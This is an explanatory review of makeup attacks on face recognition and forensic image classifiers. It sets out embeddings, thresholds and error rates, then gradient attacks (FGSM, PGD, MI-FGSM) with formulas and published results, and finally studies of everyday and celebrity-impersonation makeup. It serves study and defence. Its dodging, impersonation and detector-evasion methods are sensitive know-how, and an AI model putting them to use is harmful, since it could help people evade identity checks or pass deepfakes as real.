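# Makeup attacks on face recognition and forensic image classifiers

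## How face recognition and forensic classifiers reach a decision

A makeup attack uses cosmetics to make a computer system reach a wrong decision about a face. The attacker may apply real cosmetics to skin or add them to a photograph with software. The targets are face recognisers and forensic classifiers. A face recogniser works out whose face an image shows, for example at a border gate or when a bank customer logs in with a selfie. A forensic classifier checks whether the image is genuine. Depending on its purpose, it may look for a deepfake (a face that a neural network generated or swapped in), a morph (a blend of two people's faces) or a person in disguise. Recognisers compare a face with stored faces, whereas most forensic classifiers assess an image by itself, so makeup causes errors in different ways.

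### From a photograph to a similarity score

A face recogniser first uses a detector to find the face and locate its landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the usual first step of any fully automated system. If the detector finds no face, the later stages have no input and the person goes unmatched.

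The software then aligns the face. It calculates the rotation, scaling and shift that bring a few landmarks, commonly the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, closest to fixed positions on a template. It applies that transformation to the image and cuts out a small square. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced one of the most common recognisers in this research, uses five landmarks and a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. Alignment removes differences unrelated to identity, such as a tilted head, but it also resamples the image. In the set-up used in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), a region about 199 pixels wide shrinks to 112, so any fine pattern an attacker has drawn reaches the network at a smaller scale.

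A neural network then turns the crop into an embedding, which in ArcFace is a list of 512 numbers. The individual numbers usually have no meaning that a person could name. The useful information is in the direction of the whole list, treated as a vector. The vectors should point in nearly the same direction for two photographs of one person and in different directions for photographs of different people.

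Training produces this property. ArcFace starts as a classifier over thousands of known people, each of whom has a centre vector. For each training photograph, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) depends on the angle θ between the photograph's embedding and each centre:

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

Here θ_y is the angle to the correct person's centre, the θ_j are the angles to everyone else's, and s is a scale that Deng and colleagues set to 64. The margin m is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. Adding m to θ_y lowers the correct person's score, so training keeps pulling a person's photographs together even after the classifier identifies them correctly. Developers then discard the classification layer and keep the part that computes embeddings. The recogniser can therefore compare people who never appeared in its training data.

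The comparison itself is short. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means two face embeddings are more alike. Some papers, such as *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), use cosine distance instead, which is one minus the similarity. A match then falls below the threshold rather than above it.

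Suppose an embedding had only three numbers and a system stored (2, 2, 1) for a certain woman. A new photograph of her without makeup gives (2, 1, 2). The dot product is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. With a threshold of 0.30, the system declares a match. She then puts on makeup, and the embedding becomes (2, −2, 1). The dot product drops to 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 and the similarity to 0.11, so the system no longer declares a match. The makeup has increased the angle between her vector and the stored one from 27 degrees to 84, and any angle above about 73 degrees falls below the threshold.

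### Where the threshold comes from

The similarity score is not the probability that two faces belong to the same person, as Grother, Ngan and Watson stress in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They add that different products score on different scales. The system's owner chooses the threshold as a matter of policy.

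Engineers usually choose the threshold by fixing a tolerable false-accept rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that the recogniser wrongly accepts as the same person. (NIST calls the corresponding rate for single comparisons the false match rate.) They collect many pairs of different people, known as impostor pairs, and compute each pair's similarity score. For a false-accept rate of 1% on 1,000 such pairs, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, because ten pairs score at or above it, assuming no ties. *AIFR* (2026), a paper on recognising people through makeup, states the general rule that, for a target rate r, the threshold is the (1 − r) quantile of the impostor scores, or the higher score if the quantile falls between two, and any pair that reaches it is accepted. In one of its demographic tests, NIST set a threshold in much the same way using mugshots, at a far stricter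 rate of 3 in 100,000.

Each recogniser needs its own threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues used all 124,750 pairs of 500 portraits to calibrate four recognisers to a false-accept rate of 1% on aligned crops. The thresholds were 0.179 for IR152, 0.271 for IRSE50, 0.288 for MobileFace and 0.467 for FaceNet. A similarity of 0.30 would therefore count as a match on the first three but not on FaceNet. The calibration also has to use the same kind of input as the later test, and published studies have not always done this.

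The more comparisons a system makes, the stricter its threshold should be. Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, while identification compares it with everyone in a database. At a false-accept rate of 1%, a stranger has a 1% chance of matching a single stored person, but about a 63% chance of matching at least one of 100, if the comparisons are independent. This is one reason systems use much lower rates in practice. The slides by Grother and colleagues chart accuracy at one false match in a million.

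A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also misses more genuine matches. Grother and colleagues list cosmetics among the causes of such misses, along with ageing, injury and poor images. A strict threshold therefore makes it easier for an attacker to avoid being matched with their own images and harder to be matched with someone else's. A makeup attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the false-accept rate at which the researchers measured it.

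### How a forensic classifier differs

A typical deepfake detector also begins by finding and cropping the face, but it does not compare the face with a stored one. A neural network maps the crop to a single score for how likely the image is to be fake, and the detector labels the image fake if the score exceeds a threshold.

During training, the network learns to separate images labelled "real" from images labelled "fake", often by fine detail. Many deepfake methods generate a face and blend it into an existing picture, which can leave skin that is too smooth, noise that differs from the surroundings, or a faint edge where the two parts join. Foundation, blush and eyeliner also change skin texture, local colour and edges, so there is good reason to expect makeup to affect such a detector. It might hide a trace of manipulation or look like one.

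Another family of forensic classifiers detects presentation attacks. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) quotes an international standard that defines a presentation attack as showing an object or a human feature to a biometric sensor in a way intended to interfere with the system's policy. Examples include holding up a printed photograph and wearing a silicone mask. The algorithms in that NIST evaluation returned a yes-or-no decision and a score from −1 (certainly no attack) to +1 (certainly an attack).

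Some classifiers examine the face in parts. *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (2026) describes a system that aligns the face, finds its landmarks and cuts out seven regions, including the forehead, each eye and each cheek, to analyse alongside the full face. Others compare the new image with a trusted reference image. In *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020) propose a detector that classifies the difference between the two images' embeddings. They reason that a detector with only the new image would probably just detect makeup, and most people who wear makeup are not attempting an attack.

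### Counting a classifier's errors

Papers on forensic classifiers use several error measures, and all of them can come from one small table. Imagine a detector that has judged 100 fake and 300 real images:

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Real images | 15 | 285 | 300 |

Precision is the share of flagged images that are fake, here 80 of 95, or 84%. Recall is the share of fakes that the detector flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of real images that it does not flag, here 285 of 300, or 95%.

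Research on presentation attacks uses error rates instead of recall and specificity. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector misses, which is 20% in the table. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine images that it wrongly flags, which is 5%. If the fakes are treated as attacks, APCER is one minus recall and BPCER is one minus specificity. Rathgeb and colleagues note that the standard defines APCER separately for each type of attack, so a detector may have a low APCER for masks and a high one for makeup.

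The two error rates trade off against each other. If the operator lowers the score needed for a flag, the detector might catch 90 of the fakes and wrongly flag 30 of the real images. Both error rates would then be 10%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate. It is convenient for comparing detectors, but few operators would want to run one at that setting. Ngan and colleagues instead report APCER with BPCER held at 1%, for services that must avoid inconveniencing honest users, and BPCER with APCER held at 1%, for services where fraud is the greater concern.

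Precision depends on the mix of real and fake images. If the detector in the table examines 10,000 images, of which 100 are fake, it still catches 80 fakes but now flags 495 real images. Its precision falls from 84% to 14%, even though it catches the same share of fakes and wrongly flags the same share of real images as before.

Suppose an attacker adds makeup to all 100 fakes in the original set and the detector catches only 40 of them. Recall halves to 40% and APCER rises to 60%. Precision drops only to 73%, which understates the damage. Specificity stays at 95% because the real images are unchanged. A fuller test would add makeup to those too, since real people wear it.

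The attack success rate is usually the number of successes divided by the number of attacked images, as in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). In this example, 60 of the 100 fakes pass with makeup, so the rate is 60%. But 20 of the fakes had passed without makeup. If the same 20 still pass, the makeup changed the verdict on 40 of the 80 fakes that the detector caught without makeup, or 50%. Both figures are legitimate, but readers need to know which one a paper reports.

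### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker can have two goals against a face recogniser. Dodging means keeping a person from being matched to their own identity, so the similarity between the attacked image and that person's stored image must fall below the threshold. Impersonation means getting the person matched to a particular other identity, so the similarity to the target's stored image must reach the threshold. Dodging is usually easier because the attacked image's vector can move in any direction away from the stored one. Against a deepfake detector, the attacker's goal is to make a fake pass as real.

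An image that successfully impersonates someone else does not always dodge recognition as its true owner. If the threshold is 0.30, an image with a similarity of 0.35 to both its true owner and the target matches both. Ngan and colleagues used their impersonation attacks in the evasion test too, because someone who tries to look like another person is also trying not to look like themselves. But Parlayıcı and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues which found that successful impersonation does not guarantee successful dodging when the attacker has no access to the model.

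A threat model also specifies the attacker's access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) both use this calculation. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the parameters, but what they can do varies widely. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who can submit images and observe the output, whereas the attacker in the study by Guetta and colleagues can only change their face before walking past a camera.

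A black-box attacker often develops an attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hopes that it will also deceive the target. Success against the target is called transfer. Guetta and colleagues, for instance, design makeup against FaceNet and test it against ArcFace. Researchers commonly take several recognisers, optimise the attack on all but one and test it on the one left out. That model is a reasonable stand-in for an unknown system, though a commercial product may differ from public models in its training data and in how it prepares images.

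The attacker also faces limits on what they may change. Wang and colleagues write a conventional digital attack as x_adv = x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is a change spread over all of it. A perturbation budget caps δ, for example at 16 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. For attacks that cover only part of a face, they use x_adv = (1 − M)·x + M·p, where the mask M marks the area and p is the pattern placed there. Makeup fits the second formula better. Eyeshadow can change the eyelids by far more than 16 levels while leaving the chin unchanged, so a per-pixel budget is a poor measure of how much makeup a person is wearing.

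Whether a technique is called an "attack" depends on perspective. Some of this research aims to protect people from being recognized without their consent, so Lagogiannis and colleagues call the recognition system the attacker and the person in the photograph the defender. One paper may therefore report as protection what another reports as dodging.

### Three things called makeup attacks

The simplest kind of attack applies cosmetics without using a model to optimise where the colour goes. A makeup artist may copy a celebrity's features or hide a client's own, and software may draw lipstick and eyeliner at facial landmarks in a photograph. Rathgeb and colleagues point out that intent separates the attack from everyday makeup use. An image alone may not reveal that intent. Several early collections of makeup photographs came from YouTube tutorials whose makers were not trying to fool a recogniser.

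In the second kind, an algorithm optimises makeup in a digital image. It adjusts the makeup's colour, position or texture according to a surrogate model's response, and is designed to keep the result looking like cosmetics. The finished file can go directly to the target, so the pixels can keep the exact values the algorithm found. This suits someone who uploads photographs, and it allows patterns that no brush could reproduce.

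The third kind is optimised makeup on a real face. Someone has to reproduce the digital design by hand, limited by their own precision and the colours cosmetics come in. According to *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a physical change must then survive lens distortion, sensor noise, the camera's colour correction and image compression before it reaches the recogniser. The wearer also moves through changing light and turns their head, and cannot adjust the design once the camera is running. Success in a digital image is therefore weak evidence that a design will work on skin. However, a digital design is useless at a guarded checkpoint with a trusted camera until someone wears it.

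## FGSM and PGD, the gradient-based baselines

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) work on digital images. With either method, the attacker uses a model they can inspect to calculate a faint, noise-like pattern, then adds it to the whole image. Researchers often use them as baselines for other attacks, including makeup, because both methods need little computation, have few settings and apply to any network whose gradients the attacker can compute.

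### FGSM: one step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM with an argument about linear models. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum w · x, where x lists the pixel values and w the weights. Adding a change η to the image changes the score by w · η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. This change is η = ε · sign(w), where sign gives +1, −1 or 0 for each entry. The score then rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight.

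Images have a very large n. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, counting red, green and blue separately. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is also 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 of 255 levels. The score then rises by about 3.8. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by only 0.02, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

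A neural network is not linear, but it behaves almost linearly over a small enough change. For a small η, the loss J is approximately

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇_x J

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, which gives the FGSM formula:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x_adv the attacked one, y the correct label and θ the model's parameters. The loss J(θ, x, y) is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇_x J gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Because the formula keeps only the sign of the gradient, pixels that barely affect the loss change as much as those that affect it strongly. The perturbation budget ε limits each pixel separately, so the attacker has no reason to change any pixel by less than the full amount.

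Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. For a linear classifier, the linear approximation gives the most damaging change exactly. With ε at 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A far smaller change, with ε at 0.007, altered the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph. That value matched the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can store.

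### PGD: small steps with a limit

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for the whole jump. If ε is large, the gradient may point elsewhere by the time the image has moved that far. PGD takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, with the notation matched to the formula above, each step is

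x_(t+1) = Π_(x+S) [ x_t + α · sign(∇_x J(θ, x_t, y)) ]

The image after t steps is x_t, and α is the step size. S is the set of allowed changes, so x+S contains every image the attacker may produce. The projection Π replaces an image outside x+S with the nearest one inside it. If S allows each pixel value to change by up to ε, the projection clips each value to the range from x − ε to x + ε. Software normally also clips values to the range an image file can store.

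With ε = 8 and α = 2, FGSM moves a pixel value of 100 straight to 92 or 108. PGD might start at a random point in the allowed range, say 103, and step up to 105 and then 107. Another step would give 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If changes elsewhere in the image then reverse the sign of this pixel's gradient, the next step takes it back to 106, a correction FGSM can't make because it takes only one step.

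Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random starts for each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). The runs ended at different images but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better than PGD, although they could not rule out rare, isolated images with a much higher loss.

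Papers use the name PGD for slightly different procedures. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) distinguishes PGD from iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), which starts at the original image and takes T steps of size ε/T. I-FGSM can never leave the allowed range, so it needs no projection. PGD needs projection because it starts from a random point and may take larger steps. Some papers also use the name PGD for a version that starts at the original image and clips.

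### MI-FGSM: momentum for transfer

More steps make an attack stronger against the model on which the attacker builds it, but can weaken it against others. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compare this to overfitting: the noise settles into a peak of the loss that exists only for one model. Their remedy, the momentum iterative method or MI-FGSM, follows a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one:

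g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇_x J(x_t, y) / ‖∇_x J(x_t, y)‖₁

x_(t+1) = x_t + α · sign(g_(t+1))

The running total g starts at zero. The decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step, and with μ = 0 the method becomes I-FGSM. The expression ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a gradient's entries. Dividing by it keeps an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The step size α is ε/T.

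Dong and colleagues used Inception v3, an image classifier, to generate noise, then tested it on that model and a related one, Inception v4. FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images against v3 and 28.2% against v4. I-FGSM reached 100% against v3 but only 22.8% against v4, so the extra steps made transfer worse. MI-FGSM reached 100% against v3 and 48.8% against v4. Its success rate was only 7.8% against a network trained on attacked images from several models.

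Attackers can also build the noise on several surrogate models at once, on the reasoning that noise that fools several models is more likely to fool another. Dong and colleagues found that this works best when the attacker averages the models' raw scores before calculating the loss.

### Choosing the loss

All three methods leave the choice of loss open, and it differs between the two kinds of target. A deepfake detector is a classifier with the labels "real" and "fake", so the usual loss is cross-entropy. For a fake image that the detector considers fake with probability p, this is

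J = −log p

At p = 0.99 the loss is 0.01, and at p = 0.01 it is 4.6. Raising the loss therefore pushes the image towards "real". An attacker can instead lower the loss for the label they want. With only two labels, both methods produce the same FGSM noise, because making "fake" less likely makes "real" more likely.

A face recogniser in use has no such labels, so the attacker works on the similarity between embeddings instead. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, use this loss in a momentum attack on ArcFace:

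L(x′) = cos( f(A(x)), f(A(x′)) )

The recogniser f computes the embedding, A finds, crops and resizes the face, and x′ is the attacked image. For dodging, the attacker subtracts each step instead of adding it, to lower the similarity. For impersonation, the attacker replaces f(A(x)) with the target person's embedding and raises the similarity.

In a dodging attack that uses only one photograph, the first gradient step has no direction to follow, because the image's similarity to itself is already at its maximum, where the gradient is zero. The attacker can avoid this by starting with a little random noise or by comparing the image with another photograph of the same person.

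Croft and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels and ran the attack for 100 steps. It succeeded on nearly every image when the attacker and the recogniser used the same face detector, but using different detectors cut success by up to 78% across the three attacks tested.

MI-FGSM's success against a recogniser the attacker cannot inspect depends heavily on the perturbation budget, ε. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the attack for 50 steps on 300 portraits, testing each of four recognisers with noise built on the other three. Dodging succeeded on 3.2% of images when ε was 8 levels, 59.6% at 16 and 96.3% at 32. Those rates are for whole photographs that the researchers had only resized. Proper alignment lowered the rate at 16 levels by 22 points.

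### What the attacks do to deepfake detectors

An attacker who has the detector's parameters can usually defeat it. In *CAMME*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attacked their detector of the same name and four earlier ones, using 1,700 fake images from the image generator GLIDE. They set ε to 0.1 and ran 20 PGD steps of 0.01, starting from the original image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this ε allows changes of about 25 of 255 levels, three times what Croft and colleagues allowed.

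The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The detector in the earlier worked example, with a precision of 84% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 score of 82%.

| Detector | What it uses | F1 before attack | F1 under FGSM | F1 under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE-FAKE | Image and caption | 98.86% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| UnivCLIP | Visual features | 97.63% | 43.04% | 21.43% |
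| UnivConv2B | Visual features | 99.97% | 66.56% | 66.68% |
| DCT | Frequency patterns | 99.20% | 2.31% | 0.00% |
| CAMME | Image, caption and frequency patterns | 99.65% | 96.14% | 89.01% |

DE-FAKE and the frequency-based detector failed almost completely. CAMME held up far better, which Khan and colleagues attribute to its combination of three kinds of evidence. But part of the gap may exist because CAMME uses captions that another model writes for each image. Gradients do not pass directly through written words, so a standard gradient attack may leave the captions largely unchanged. An attack designed to target the caption step could do more damage.

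The scores for UnivConv2B are hard to interpret. A detector gets an F1 score of 66.7% if it catches half of the fakes and raises no false alarms, but also if it flags every image in a set that is half real and half fake. The test images were also general scenes, not faces. The results show how fragile fake-image detectors can be, but they are weak evidence about detectors that examine faces.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) did test faces in *Making DeepFakes more spurious*. They proposed a network that removes the traces a deepfake generator leaves in an image, and used FGSM and PGD for comparison. They calculated the noise on one detector, Xception, then showed the same attacked images to five others. The table gives the share of fakes that each detector still caught.

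| Detector | What it uses | Before attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception (white-box) | Pixels | 99.86% | 4.43% | 0.01% |
| Patch-CNN | Pixels in small regions | 92.13% | 12.36% | 9.81% |
| DCTA | Frequency patterns | 90.66% | 33.18% | 25.37% |
| F³-Net | Frequency patterns | 99.97% | 49.62% | 45.73% |
| LF | Learned traces of the generator | 91.55% | 16.00% | 15.55% |
| NF | Noise pattern of the generator | 71.12% | 28.21% | 25.70% |

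PGD defeated Xception and also worked well against Patch-CNN, which shares some of Xception's structure. Averaged over the five detectors the attacker had not used, PGD cut the share of fakes caught from 89% to 24%. Liu and colleagues describe transfer to the other types of detector as poor, which is fair for F³-Net, as it still caught almost half of the fakes, but understates the effect on the rest. Transfer weakened considerably once the detectors had some protection. After blurred, cropped, compressed and noisy images were added to the training data, the six detectors caught 46% of PGD fakes on average, and training on PGD images themselves raised this to 72%.

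The noise in this study was probably stronger than the stated budget, an ε of 0.003, which is less than one brightness level. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by ε, so at that budget the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality in decibels, should be about 20 · log₁₀(1/ε), or 50 dB. Liu and colleagues measured 30 dB, which fits an ε of about 0.031, or 8 levels, ten times the stated budget.

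Transfer varied even more in an earlier study of video. In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues attacked four detectors from the top three teams in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public competition. They used an iterative sign attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, and they reduced the gap between the detector's raw scores for the original and desired labels instead of using cross-entropy. The attack changed the predicted label on every video when they had access to the detector. Against the other detectors, its success rate ranged from 12% to 94%. They then recalculated the perturbation to withstand random shifts, rescaling and added noise, which raised the range to 33.5–99% but also increased the average change.

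A 2025 competition produced a much worse result for transfer. Entrants had to make four detectors, two of which the organisers kept hidden, accept 1,403 AI-generated images as real. Scores depended on both success and similarity to the original image. In *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025*, Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025) tried ordinary edits such as blurring, then patches of noise on part of the image, then noise over the whole image. The patches had to be large and conspicuous to work. Noise over the whole image best balanced success and similarity, and the team placed third with it. For the larger images, they used a variant of I-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step.

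The competition team's noise succeeded on 98.6% and 98.0% of images against the two known detectors, but on only 3.2% and 3.8% against the hidden ones. The team had trained a surrogate with the same architecture as one of the hidden detectors, and they suspect the noise transferred poorly because the training data differed. The other hidden detector worked on frequencies instead of colours. Liu and colleagues had trained nearly all of their detectors on the same data, which may have made transfer easier. Their noise was also more visible. Their PGD images scored 0.84 on the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical images, while the competition entry averaged 0.93.

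The result on patches is somewhat relevant to makeup, which also covers only part of a face, but the competition penalised any visible change. Göller and colleagues note that patches remain useful when an attacker does not need to hide them. A person can wear conspicuous eyeshadow without arousing suspicion, so a score based on invisibility would underrate it as an attack.

### Why nobody can wear this noise

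To use FGSM or PGD at a trusted camera, an attacker would have to put the pattern on their face.

The first obstacle is that the calculation assigns a change to nearly every pixel, including those showing the eyes, teeth, hair and background, while makeup can reach only some of them. Leaving out the rest removes part of the pattern, so the attacker would have to recalculate the changes using only the pixels that makeup can reach.

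Precision is a harder problem. If a crop 112 pixels wide spans about 16 centimetres, each pixel covers a square of skin roughly 1.4 millimetres across. Neighbouring squares may need opposite changes, with separate values for red, green and blue. At a budget of 8 levels, each change is about 3% of the full brightness range. Turning slightly towards a lamp can alter the skin's brightness by more than that. The pattern would also have to line up with the pixel grid the recogniser receives. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that shifting this grid by half a pixel could reduce MI-FGSM's dodging success by as much as 55.5 percentage points.

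Even perfectly applied makeup would not solve the timing problem, because the gradient is specific to one image x, with its own pose, expression and lighting. Neekhara and colleagues had to solve a new optimisation problem for every video frame. A person in front of a live camera would need to know each frame before the camera captured it, then change their makeup before the next.

A universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images, is a partial way around this. Neekhara and colleagues trained such patterns on 100 videos. The patterns succeeded on every test video against the detector used in training, and on 20% to 94.5% of test videos against other detectors. But they needed a budget of 40 levels, which made them easier to see, and the researchers still added them digitally to each face crop. This solved the timing problem, but the patterns were no easier to reproduce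 on skin.

The noise can also closely follow the model's structure. Levy and Liebmann (2024), in *Nearly Solved?*, ran PGD against LaDeDa, a deepfake detector that judges an image in patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The resulting noise contained a grid of 9-pixel squares, a pattern no cosmetic style would produce by accident.

An attacker can also use gradients to optimise the colour and position of makeup, but this gives them far less freedom than FGSM or PGD, which can adjust 37,632 pixel values independently.

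## What ordinary makeup and skilled disguise do to face recognition

Makeup can change a face recogniser's decision even when no algorithm designed it. Most of the evidence comes from online images of women in makeup tutorials and of artists who made themselves up to look like celebrities. Everyday makeup causes modern recognisers few problems, but a skilled artist's disguise can cause many.

### What cosmetics change in an image

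Eckert, Kose and Dugelay (2013), in *Facial Cosmetics Database and Impact Analysis on Automatic Face Recognition*, divided makeup into eight steps after watching numerous tutorials. Five concern the eyes and eyebrows. Eyeliner and mascara darken the rim of the eye, which raises its contrast with the skin and makes the eye look larger. Eyeshadow emphasises the crease of the lid. An eyebrow pencil changes the shape of the brow and can make it appear higher or lower. The other three steps are foundation, cheek colour and lip makeup. Lipstick and lip liner raise the contrast of the mouth and can change its apparent size. Foundation evens out skin colour and covers blemishes, but also hides some of the shadows that reveal a face's shape.

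*Spoofing Faces Using Makeup* (Chen, Dantcheva and colleagues, 2017) describes contouring, in which people apply very dark powder under the cheekbones or around the edge of the face to suggest a hollow, and very bright cream to suggest a raised surface. An ordinary camera records brightness and colour but not depth, so a painted shadow can pass for a real one in a single photograph. The illusion probably weakens when the head turns or the light moves, because the painted shadows stay in the same place on the face.

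These changes are unlikely to affect an embedding equally. In a 112-pixel crop, pores disappear, thin eyeliner is about one pixel wide and an eyebrow is several pixels deep. Training also matters, because a recogniser trained on photographs of the same woman with and without lipstick learns to give lip colour less weight. For a similar reason, Rathgeb and colleagues expected makeup to alter an embedding more when it changes the apparent shape of the face than when it changes only the skin. They did not test this directly, but they noted a rather low success rate for attacks that only copied a makeup style. Redrawn eyebrows, a different apparent eye size or mouth outline, and heavy contouring are therefore the changes most likely to affect the embedding.

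Makeup can also interfere with face detection, the step before recognition. SPIE Newsroom's *Makeup challenges automated face recognition systems* (2013) mentions Adam Harvey's CV Dazzle project, which explored tribal paint and high-fashion styling as ways to defeat detection, but these styles are conspicuous to people nearby.

### Everyday makeup: YMU and VMU

Dantcheva, Chen and Ross carried out the first systematic study of makeup and face recognition in 2012. Their YouTube Makeup dataset, YMU, contained four images from makeup tutorials for each of 99 women, two without makeup and two with it. They explained in SPIE Newsroom the following year that they were interested in people who evade recognition by accident. They tested one commercial recogniser and three others that used hand-designed measures of facial texture.

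The researchers compared pairs of images of the same woman: both without makeup, both with makeup, or one of each. The mixed pairs produced substantially more errors than the other two kinds. *Impact and Detection of Facial Beautification in Face Recognition* (Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch, 2019) gives the equal error rate, the point at which false accepts and missed matches are equally frequent, for one of the texture-based recognisers. It was 3.78% on faces without makeup and 15.89% with makeup.

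Face recognition worked well when both images showed makeup, which suggests that the problem was the mismatch between photographs rather than makeup itself. If so, a woman who wears her usual makeup in her passport photograph should be recognized nearly as well when she wears it at the border. But two images from one tutorial probably show the same application of makeup, which makes them easier to match than images of two applications months apart.

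Lighting and camera angle can also change during a tutorial. A second dataset, Virtual Makeup (VMU), reduces that problem. According to West Virginia University's *Makeup Dataset* page, software added lipstick, eye makeup or a full makeover to existing photographs of 51 women. On three subsets of VMU, the same texture-based recogniser had equal error rates between 2.90% and 5.44%, far below its result on YMU. Differences besides makeup between the YMU images may explain part of the gap, or the software may have applied lighter makeup.

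Dantcheva and her co-authors found that eye makeup had the strongest effect. Recognisers that worked on greyscale images also lost accuracy, so colour alone could not explain the errors.

Eckert and colleagues studied the amount of makeup in more detail, using 339 images from tutorials in which the makeup built up step by step. They graded the makeup in each image and used a texture-based recogniser to identify the person from 50 reference photographs. Heavy makeup cut the identification rate to two thirds of the rate for bare faces. In tests of the eye region alone, moderate makeup barely reduced identification, but heavy makeup did reduce it. They suggest that moderate eye makeup sharpens a person's own contours, whereas heavy makeup covers them with something more uniform. Lip makeup improved identification from the mouth alone, although results for the mouth were poor in every condition.

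The same researchers then replaced the bare-faced reference photographs with moderately made-up ones, and identification improved. Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch cite the study as evidence that similar makeup in both photographs can help a recogniser. The experiment cannot really show this, because the new references came from the same recording sessions as the test images and shared their lighting and camera settings, while the original references came from different sessions.

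Texture-based recognisers are long out of date. By 2018 a neural network by Banerjee and Das had an equal error rate of 4.28% on YMU, according to the 2019 overview, although it had the help of first copying the makeup from one photograph to the other. *Investigation into the reliability of facial recognition systems* tested the open-source recogniser dlib and checked the results with two others, Verilook and VGGFace. Neither makeup nor facial expression had a significant effect alone, but the two together did. A person who smiles in heavy makeup may therefore be harder to match than either change alone would suggest.

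### Making oneself up as a celebrity: MIFS

After studying accidental evasion, Chen and colleagues turned to impersonation. Their Makeup Induced Face Spoofing dataset, MIFS, contains 107 transformations from YouTube tutorials in which women made themselves up as celebrities. Each transformation has two images of the woman before makeup, two of her after it and two of the celebrity. The researchers found the celebrity photographs on the web and tried to choose those that most resembled the finished makeup, which favours the attack. But some of the women may have worked from memory, and none was trying to fool a recogniser, which would weaken the attack.

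Makeup usually raised the subject's similarity score with the target celebrity. On a commercial recogniser, the scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.61 before the makeup and from 0.13 to 0.77 after it. Chen and colleagues also placed the celebrities among 13,120 photographs of other people and searched for the best match to each subject. For one subject, makeup moved two targets to first place, one from 734th and the other from 1,880th. In other cases, makeup lowered the target's rank, from first to 13th in one and from 745th to 1,331st in another.

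A higher similarity does not necessarily amount to a successful attack. Chen and colleagues proposed two "spoofing indices", both of the form

SI = 1 − min |φ(A, T) − φ_genuine|

Here φ(A, T) is the similarity between an image of the subject in makeup and an image of the target. The genuine score φ_genuine compares two photographs of the target in one index and two of the made-up subject in the other. The minimum selects the closest result among the available image pairs. An index near 1 is supposed to indicate success, but an attack that would fail can also produce one when the scores being subtracted are close together. VGG-Face, the neural network tested, gave the dataset's before-and-after comparisons scores between only about 0.30 and 0.46. The indices also do not measure how many impostors would pass a given threshold.

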